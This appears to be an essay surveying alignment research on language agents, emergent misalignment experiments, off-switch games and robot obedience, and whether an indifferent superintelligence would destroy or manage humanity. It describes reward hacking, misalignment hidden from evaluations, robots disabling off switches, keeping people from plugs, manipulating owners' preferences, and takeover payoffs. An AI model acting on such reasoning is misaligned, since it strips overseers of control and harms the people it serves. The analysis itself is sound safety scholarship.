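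Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made that argument in 2023 in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its beliefs, desires and plans in files of ordinary sentences. Researchers placed several in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours to vote for him.

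A language agent's goal can be written as an ordinary sentence, so designers don't have to turn it into a formula. In an earlier experiment, researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one and rely on the language model's common sense to rule out flipping it. Designers could add "do not harm humans" in the same way, and people or weaker AI systems could read the agent's plans before it carried them out.

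Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put figures on the benefit, starting from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Given that AI with general human-level abilities arrives, Carlsmith estimated a 0.4 chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. If so, he gave a 0.65 chance that some systems would meet inputs that made them seek power, then a 0.4 chance that this would grow into permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a 0.95 chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Together:

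0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the two probabilities of 0.4 "very substantially" and the 0.65 "moderately". If those words mean a tenfold reduction and a halving, the risk falls from 10% to about 0.05%. If they mean a halving and a reduction by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%. The reduction is therefore 200-fold or about fivefold, depending only on what the adverbs mean. The figures show how the argument works, but they don't measure how much safer language agents are.

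### The cancer cure

Russell's best-known illustration of a badly specified goal comes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure.

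A simple calculation shows where the goal goes wrong. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million a year. Suppose ordinary trials would take ten years and trials on everyone would take one. A system scored only on time would choose the trials on everyone, however many people they killed. If it were scored on deaths instead, ordinary trials would mean 90 million deaths before the cure, and trials on everyone would mean 9 million plus any deaths from the new tumours among about 8 billion people. The system would choose ordinary trials if the tumours killed more than about 1% of those people. Otherwise it would run the trials on everyone, and nobody's refusal to take part would affect the score.

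Thorstad doubts that a system sophisticated enough to do all this would need its goals spelled out so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The response listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all humans with tumours to speed up the research. The answer was no, because its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

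Thorstad had given GPT-4o the goal of finding a cure as quickly as possible, but it supplied the purpose people normally have in mind when they want a cure. This is evidence against the idea that a very capable machine would ruin the world by taking an instruction literally. Language models seem to be good at working out what people mean.

But the exchange shows what GPT-4o understands, and an indifferent system that understood people equally well would have reason to give the same answer. GPT-4o also gave up nothing by refusing, since no score depended on finding a cure. And Thorstad described the harmful plan and asked GPT-4o to judge it. A system searching millions of plans for the fastest one would have to notice the harm without being asked, and then choose a slower plan.

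Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the related worry that the language model inside an agent might have goals of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, that its internal settings don't change while the agent runs, and that any scheme it stored in the agent's memory would be readable. This reply assumes that developers don't train the model on the agent's work. If they do, they again rely on a score that may leave something out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent whose trainers scored its attempts to grasp a ball by human approval. The agent learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to have grasped the ball.

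### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* test how robust a language model's good behaviour is. In the original work, *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that already behaved well, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Misaligned models in the original experiments scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

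According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming. Secure code did not produce it, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. In the educational case the flawed code was much the same, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. This suggests that the models had learned something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user's program.

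Dubiński and colleagues then found that several apparent fixes only hid the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-4.1, on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both alone and with an added instruction to answer in a programming format. The instruction resembled the training examples but didn't ask for anything harmful. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

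| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, questions alone | GPT-4o, programming format | GPT-4.1, questions alone | GPT-4.1, programming format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have passed nearly all these models. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct did not remove the effect. The educational comparison was also weaker evidence than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on those examples misbehaved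 when a prompt resembled them.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn different characters for different circumstances, and that small cues decide which one appears. This fits the content of human writing, which expresses a great deal of moral concern but also depicts swindlers, fanatics and poisoners. A model that predicts text well must be able to imitate them all. Human data can therefore give a system moral concern without making it the motive for everything the system does.

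Other researchers have questioned how deep the effect goes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the recovery are brittle and depend on superficial features of the data.

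Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. Their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests stayed largely the same. The question in Thorstad's exchange, whether the model would give everyone tumours, is a harmful request, and a model could keep refusing such requests after its behaviour elsewhere had become harmful.

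*Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned a model using its own ethical self-assessment, prompted by a version of Asimov's laws of robotics. This restored aligned behaviour at every stage of misalignment they tested, and they infer that the misaligned model could still tell right from wrong. If so, it was an example of the agent Häggström described, because it had moral knowledge but did not act on it until it was trained further.

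These results don't show whether moral concern survives long reinforcement learning. Rao et al. and Dubiński et al. both used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Dubiński et al. tried to come closer to reinforcement learning by training the model on its own answers, which tended to reduce hidden misalignment but did not eliminate it. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid et al., in which a model was still misaligned in some contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is evidence about whether reinforcement learning can correct misalignment, not about what happens when developers start with a well-behaved model and reward it for years of other work.

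Reward training may preserve concern for people in some situations and weaken it in others, because it acts on behaviour that changes the score. If concern for people never lowers a coding model's score, the training does little directly to change that concern. If harmful shortcuts raise the score and the graders miss them, the training weakens concern in the situations where it conflicts with success. The insecure-code experiments suggest that the damage might then spread to situations the training never included.

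### Telling concern from a manner of speaking

A trained system has a moral reference point if effects on people change its choices for those people's own sake, even when sparing them makes its other goals harder to achieve. It doesn't need feelings, a correct theory of ethics, or moral language, which a system can learn without having a moral reference point.

Researchers could try to separate the two by varying harm and vocabulary independently. Suppose a language agent manages a waterworks and scores points for saving money. In each trial, it chooses between a cheaper plan and a more expensive one.

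| The cheaper plan | An agent with concern for people | An agent with only the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Puts lead in the drinking water, and the file calls this a crime against children | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Puts lead in the drinking water, but the file shows only a number in a column of readings | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Harms nobody, but the file talks of "poison" and "killing" because it concerns algae in an empty tank | Accepts it | Rejects it |

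The agent would also have to know what the lead reading meant, or a failure would show ignorance rather than indifference. Researchers could then make the safe plan require a larger sacrifice of the agent's goal. How much the agent would give up would roughly measure the weight it puts on people. They would need to repeat the trials in a programming format, in unfamiliar settings and after further reward training, since Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed in one format and failed in another.

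An indifferent agent that suspected it was being tested could pass all of these tests by choosing whatever the testers would approve of. Looking inside the model might help. Rao and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found an internal "toxic persona" feature that predicted emergent misalignment and could be used to control it. If researchers found a comparable feature for harm to people, they could suppress it and see whether the agent's choices changed or only its wording. But such internal signs are not yet dependable. Another proposed sign of misalignment is an abrupt turn in the direction of the fine-tuned weights, and when Rao and colleagues tracked it through repeated rounds of training, it did not consistently match the model's behavior.

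## How an optimizer reads human feelings, dissent and irrationality

Suppose a gardening robot is about to cut down a pear tree when the owner shouts at it to stop. The robot could treat her shout as *evidence* about what it should want, since her objection suggests that cutting down the tree is a mistake. It would then have a reason to stop. It could treat the shout as a *forecast* that she may pull out its plug, which would give it a reason either to stop or to move the plug out of her reach. Or it could treat the shout as *noise*, an outburst that reveals nothing about the tree, and have no reason to change course.

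An indifferent robot has no use for evidence about what she wants, because nothing in its objective refers to her. A robot that is trying to help her can use that evidence, but it must still decide how much her shout reveals about what she wants. Analyzing that decision mathematically shows that the robot can have good reason to ignore her.

### How much one choice reveals

The standard model assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes slip. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably she chooses. With two options, this becomes

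P(she picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value between them. If the gap is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. Some of the papers below divide by β instead of multiplying by it, so their high β describes an erratic person.

A robot can run this model backwards to infer values from choices. Suppose keeping the tree is either better for the owner by 1 or worse by 1, and the robot doesn't know which. At β = 1, she would ask to keep it 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so her request multiplies the odds that keeping it is better by about 2.7. At β = 3 the factor is about 20, and at β = 0 it is 1, so the robot learns nothing from her request.

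The machine therefore gives less weight to the choices of people it judges irrational. Three people at β = 1, choosing independently, shift the odds as much as one person at β = 3. The effect is large when the machine starts with high confidence. If the robot initially assigned a 95% probability to the owner being better off without the tree, her request would lower that to about 87% at β = 1 and 49% at β = 3.

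The robot can't infer the right β from the owner's choices alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the values. Someone who picks one of two options 73% of the time may be choosing carelessly about something that matters to her (β = 1, gap 1) or carefully about something that barely does (β = 3, gap 1/3). So when the owner wavers, the robot can't tell whether she is confused or values the options almost equally.

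Developers use this model to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with one β for everybody. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from choice to choice. Their method asks a language model how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β accordingly:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

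Here D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is the level at which the discount sets in, and k controls how sharply it sets in. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is 0.98 for a choice the judge rates 10% likely to be biased and 0.02 for one it rates 90% likely.

Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem as one example. Most people say that an outspoken woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. They built training data in which the biased answer usually won, by default three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. The judge assesses the answer as well as the question, so a person who avoids the bias keeps her full weight.

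This is a sensible way to handle the Linda problem, which has a correct answer. But if a judge blames the owner's attachment to the pear tree on the sunk cost fallacy, one of the biases in the test data, the same formula will discount her objection to felling it almost to nothing, even though there may be no correct answer to check it against.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is meant to do what is best for a person would let her switch it off. The robot is uncertain of a possible action's value to her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or tell her the plan and wait for her to decide whether to allow it.

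If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is at least as good as the robot's alternatives, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Real people do make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) restates the game with one probability for the person's preference and another for her rationality, and a similar version is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the action is worth +1 to her with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Then

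acting at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

waiting: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is the chance that the robot would be wrong to act, it waits only if it thinks she is less likely to err than it is.

| Robot's confidence (p) | Her error rate (e) | Acting | Waiting | Share of her objections that would be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
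| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.85 | 68% |

She is equally reliable in both rows. But when the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, the action is so rarely bad that most of her objections would be mistakes. The robot then does better, by her own standards, if it never lets her object.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence in some cases. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. That is hard to dispute, but the same calculation applies to adults. If an adult errs one time in ten, the robot has the same reason to withhold the switch once it is more than 90% sure that its action is right.

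The robot's confidence also has to be justified. If it believes that *p* is 0.95 when it is actually 0.6, it acts at once and gains 0.2 on average instead of 0.5. It also never hears the objections that would have corrected it.

The robot has more reason to wait when a bad action would do more harm than a good one would do good. If a bad action does her 10 units of harm instead of 1, then at *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.1 acting is worth 0.45 and waiting about 0.81. The robot would bypass her only if it were more than about 98.9% confident. A designer who wants a deferential robot could therefore make it give serious weight to the chance of doing great harm.

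Designers could also make the robot more uncertain, which would strengthen its incentive to wait. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows more quickly when it has more actions to choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is boundedly rational.

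These results do not depend on a particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and finds that five statistics always determine it.

A robot may even have reason to bypass a person who never reasons badly, if it knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The payoffs are:

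| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, for fear of a crash, and to agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The user makes no error when she is always asked, but she can't see that the older code is nearly harmless.

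Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can always leave the decision to a rational person if it first tells her everything it knows. But when she would still know less than the assistant, giving her more information or allowing limited communication can make the best assistant defer less.

### Obedience that declines with learning

The off-switch game has a single round, but a household robot would take orders for years. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step, uses the orders to estimate what its owner wants, and then takes the best action according to that estimate. They prove that unless the owner is perfectly rational, the robot that serves her best will sometimes disobey.

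In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for its owner. It learned more slowly from erratic owners, because each order revealed less, but they eventually gained more from its disobedience. In the model, the people whose orders the robot overrules most often are therefore the ones expected to benefit most from its disobedience.

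All this assumes that the robot can represent everything its owner cares about. Suppose a robot that runs a house takes account of warmth and heating bills but has no concept of fresh air. In January the owner tells it to open the windows, which would make the house colder and raise the bills. If the robot assumes that people like warmth and dislike bills, it can't explain the order by any balance between the two, so it concludes that she has made a mistake and keeps the windows shut. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made a robot more obedient and did no lasting damage.

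This matters for dissent because people often object to what a plan leaves out. An owner may want to decide for herself when to open her windows, whatever the effect on her comfort. A robot that has only a list of comforts to go by will treat her objection as noise, and each repetition as further evidence that she is unreliable.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders regardless, and check whether its own method would have led it to do the same each time. If the two often differ, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that would pass this check and still fail to do what its owner wants. It can't tell two actions apart, so it sees her repeatedly choose "the action", predicts her perfectly, and then performs the wrong one. If the action she meant was shutdown, it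 would ignore her permanently.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

So far the robot has had an estimate of how often people err. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the robot can't get this estimate from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her biases, but an observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

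Suppose a woman says every morning that she will give up cake and eats a slice every evening. She may want cake and be good at getting it. She may want to be slim but lack willpower. She may want nothing at all and eat from habit, or she may detest cake and always choose what she likes least. Each explanation pairs what she wants with how she chooses, and all four predict that she eats a slice every evening.

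For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always does what the woman does. In another, she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, which makes her perfectly rational by definition. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of about the same complexity, so we can't use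 simplicity to tell a person who wants something from a person who wants its opposite and always fails to get it. A realistic description has to be longer because it must include details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate compared with wine.

People make such judgements about each other every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these from observation. A machine needs similar assumptions, and whoever supplies them has a large say in which objections it will take into account. The result means that more data alone isn't enough, but it doesn't make the task hopeless.

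*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) can be read as supplying such assumptions. It assumes that a person starts out acting badly and improves. A novice gardener's later cuts then reveal more about her taste than her first ones, which mostly reflect her inexperience. The paper proves that some methods of inferring preferences work under this kind of assumption, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

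*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with an ambiguity that remains even if the person is almost perfectly rational, because the same order may be best for two different goals. Suppose a ladder is the only good way to pick pears, while a ladder and a hose are equally good for cleaning gutters. If the robot thinks both jobs equally likely, the order "fetch the ladder" makes it two-thirds sure that she wants pears, and it would be no surer if she were more rational. She can remove the ambiguity by choosing orders with the robot's interpretation in mind. If she always asks for the hose when she wants the gutters cleaned, and the robot expects this, it can infer from "fetch the ladder" that she wants pears.

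Both lines of work assume there is something definite to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether she has one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some values have no common measure. A man torn between caring for his parents and emigrating may change his mind every week. In the noisy-choice model, he is either unreliable or facing two options of nearly equal value. If Berlin was right, he may instead hesitate because the two options can't be measured on one scale, and a machine that calculates the answer for him would be relying on a wrong explanation of his hesitation.

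### Deference that does not depend on confidence

A robot can be uncertain about many things and still be certain of something false. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the owner, while a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The robot doesn't know which case it is in. One robot in ten also has a programming error that reverses a sign, so that −50 becomes +54.

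The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases because it expects the action to yield at least 2 points. In 5% of all runs, the robot is faulty and the action is disastrous. Averaged over all runs, the owner loses 2.5 points to these disasters. She can't make up the loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2 points to her.

Ordering the robot to shut down doesn't help. Its formula values shutdown at 0, which is less than the risky action in either case, so the robot concludes that the order must be a mistake, whatever the owner might know. The robot is unsure which case it is in, when it should be unsure whether its formula is right.

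Carey then supposes that engineers wire the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The owner can now earn 0.9 on average, because she gets 1 from a working robot and stops a faulty one. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Rewarding it for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose works if avoiding the command leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the command leaves it slightly better off. Carey concludes that theorems like those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and recommends a small module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

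Some later proposals also stop treating a shutdown order as evidence for the robot to weigh. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference its own value, and proves that in a single-step game the robot will then wait for the person however often she errs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires preferences about shutdown and about the task to be independent of each other. Similarly, a lift's emergency stop works whichever floor the passengers want.

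Such a robot would obey the owner's shout even if it were 99.9% sure she was wrong. It would also obey a frightened or malicious owner, or a toddler who could reach the button. *Core Safety Values* proves that a machine can be deferential without being beneficial, and vice versa. Designers who choose this kind of deference accept some bad human decisions so that people keep making the decisions. Carey's difficulty also remains, because the robot must have no reason to prevent the order from reaching it.

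### Dissent without evidence

The robots that overrule people in these models do so for the people's sake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, an indifferent robot would ignore its owner because her decision is only a chance event that may stop the action, and gives the robot no information about the action's value to it. Suppose she allows the action with probability *q*, regardless of its value *U* to the robot. Waiting for her decision is then worth *q* × *U*, which is never more than the better of acting (*U*) and switching off (0). If the robot scores 10 for felling the tree and the owner agrees 70% of the time, waiting is worth 7, while acting immediately is worth 10.

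*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises this to any machine that regards its goal as settled and expects that human intervention will neither teach it more about the goal nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. Other things being equal, such a machine gains whenever people become less likely to override it. Clark contrasts it with a machine that is uncertain what to want, which may prefer to defer to people. The argument does not establish what the settled machine will do about people. It might remove them, comply with them, make itself indispensable to them or influence them, depending on what each would require.

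Suppose an indifferent robot scores one point for each of 100 trees it cuts. When the owner shouts an objection, the robot puts the chance that she will stop it before it starts at 20%, up from 5%. Its expected score falls from 95 to 80, so it would give up almost 15 points to undo the change. Sparing the pear tree would lose it only one point, so the robot may well spare it if that would satisfy her.

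Dissent can therefore influence an indifferent machine only as a threat. If the robot later finds a way to lock the gate for half a point, the same shout will no longer save the tree. How strongly the woman feels affects the robot's choice only if it changes what she will do.

| Who objects to felling the tree | Robot that aims at people's good | Indifferent robot |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, by letter from abroad, with no way to reach the robot | Treats her letter as strong evidence and probably stops | Carries on |
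| Her three-year-old, standing beside the plug | Treats the protest as weak evidence and may carry on | Keeps the child away from the plug |
| A neighbour who says the trunk is full of nails | Checks the trunk | Checks the trunk, because a broken saw would cost it trees |

The neighbour's case shows that an indifferent machine can still listen to people. Her warning is about how to achieve the robot's goal, not what that goal should be. People would keep some influence for as long as they knew useful facts that the machine didn't. Clark excludes this case by assuming that the machine is confident in its own competence as well as its goal.

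The helpful robot uses β, its measure of a person's rationality, to decide how much to learn from her choices, while an indifferent robot can use it to calculate how to steer her. To get 95% compliance from someone at β = 3, the indifferent robot has to make complying about 1 better for her than refusing. At β = 1 the gap has to be about 2.9, and at β = 0 no inducement works, so the robot would have to take the decision away from her. Both robots therefore have a reason to override erratic people, the helpful one because their choices reveal little and the indifferent one because their choices are hard to control.

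*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which implies that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, not about whether anyone has manipulated the button. An indifferent robot fits that assumption well, but a robot that cares what people want may not, because an order to shut down can change its view of which outcomes are good and so make evading the order look worse than before.

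### Distress and affection

An optimizer can interpret feelings in the same ways as objections. It can treat crying as evidence, much as it treats a choice, by comparing how often a person cries when a plan harms her and when it doesn't. If she cries in 80% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones, seeing her cry should multiply the machine's estimate of the odds of harm by four. If she cries in 80% of both, her crying isn't evidence of harm, just as a baby's screams aren't if the baby screams as often at baths as at burns.

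It is hard to say whether strong feeling makes people more or less reliable. If β is fixed, people rarely err about things that matter greatly. At β = 1, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so a desperate protest would be the most trustworthy kind. But people also reason worse under pressure, as Horter and colleagues note of time pressure. If distress cut β from 1 to 1/3, a person facing a gap of 3 would choose correctly only 73% of the time. A machine that adjusted β in this way would treat people's choices as least reliable when its plans hurt them most.

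An indifferent machine would use people's distress only to predict what they will do. Upset people may pull out plugs, call their neighbours or stop working, so the machine has a reason to reduce their distress. But it has no reason to prefer removing the cause to giving them a sedative or closing a soundproof door. If the distressed person can't affect anything, it has no reason to respond at all.

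Affection is harder to read from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as though he holds it. Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win, given the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her reasoning might be able to tell which motive she had, but only if they knew what the steps in it stood for.

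If a robot aims at its owner's good, her fondness for it is weak evidence that it is serving her well, and weaker still if it has learned how to charm her. An indifferent robot can use her fondness to make her less likely to switch it off. If her fondness lowers that chance from 5% to 1% on a task worth 100 points, it raises the robot's expected score by four points, so the robot has a reason to give up as many as four points to be likeable. Systems trained on clicks or approval have a related incentive.

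Machines can also change the feelings they read. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements, after which a naive system infers from people's purchases that they love the product, and more extreme methods such as drugs and coercive brain surgery. Changing a preference may raise a machine's expected score even if the machine assigns a very low probability to the new preference being genuine. Suppose serving the owner as she is scores 10. Making her love gravel instead of trees would score 9.95 by her present preferences and 20 by the new ones, because gravel is so easy to provide. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to the new preferences being the ones that count, changing her has an expected score of 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20, or about 10.05, which is more than 10.

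If she is irrational, the robot can score more even without that small chance, by making her pursue her existing wants more efficiently than she would on her own. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such a robot "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, so it leaves out what the owner loses when the robot decides for her.

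## Whether an indifferent optimizer would destroy, spare or manage people

An indifferent optimizer has no intrinsic preference among killing people, leaving them alone and running their lives. It would choose whichever does most for its goal, which depends on how useful people are to it, what they own and how much trouble they can cause.

All the numbers in this example are invented. People's work is worth 30 points to a machine that has a use for it. If the machine destroys people and takes all their land, energy and materials, those resources are worth 10 points to it. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the machine gains and the second is what it loses by carrying out the plan, including any expected loss from human interference.

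| The machine's situation | Leave people free and trade with them | Manage them | Destroy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs human workers and would struggle to control them | 30 − 5 = **25** | 30 − 20 = 10 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| It needs human workers and can control them cheaply | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 2 = **28** | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| It has no use for human workers and could easily win a fight | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 − 1 = **9** |
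| It has no use for human workers, who can't interfere and whose resources cost more to collect than they are worth | 0 − 0 = **0** | 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

The machine has the same goal in every row. People who disagree about whether humanity would survive mostly disagree about which row describes a very capable machine, and about whether such a machine would be indifferent to people.

### When destruction pays

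In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues for the third row by considering an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. Living things store energy, and by his rough recollection of a calculation he hasn't redone for years, burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much as collecting a day's sunlight on it. The gain would come only once, but early enough for a machine to launch probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

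A common reply is that most resources lie elsewhere, so the machine could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. Soares answers that it could mine both. An indifferent machine would have reason to use the biosphere if it holds more energy than it takes to extract, even if the Sun holds more. Even a machine that never touched the Earth might freeze it by surrounding the Sun with collectors.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky estimates that an optimizer collecting the Sun's energy would give up about 0.000000045% of it by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man's wealth doesn't give him a reason to pay, and Yudkowsky argues that an optimizer indifferent to people would likewise have no reason to leave the gap.

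The same fraction weakens the argument about fuel. Ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth amounts to less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's total output. Once a machine had the whole Sun, the energy in the biosphere would add almost nothing to its supply. It would still burn the biosphere if doing so released more energy than it used, but a small drawback or risk could now outweigh the gain.

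Soares also thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in a comment on the post. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police officers for every human would need little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

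A powerful machine might need few resources to make itself safe from people by keeping them under permanent guard, which is a form of management. But guarding people would use resources every year, while killing them would use resources only once, so an indifferent machine would need some further reason to prefer guarding them.

Christiano expects destruction to be most likely when machines are weak or at war with each other. A weak machine might carry out threats to make people back down, or have no reliable way to disarm them without killing them. A machine at war with an equal might be unable to risk any delay. Suppose two machines each double their factories every month, and one loses a month by keeping the Earth habitable. It ends up with half as many factories as its rival, so its share falls from a half to a third. The two machines together lose very little by the delay, but the one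 that spares people loses a third of what it would have had. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would pose less of a threat to that AI, but nobody would be able to restrain it.

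### What trade protects

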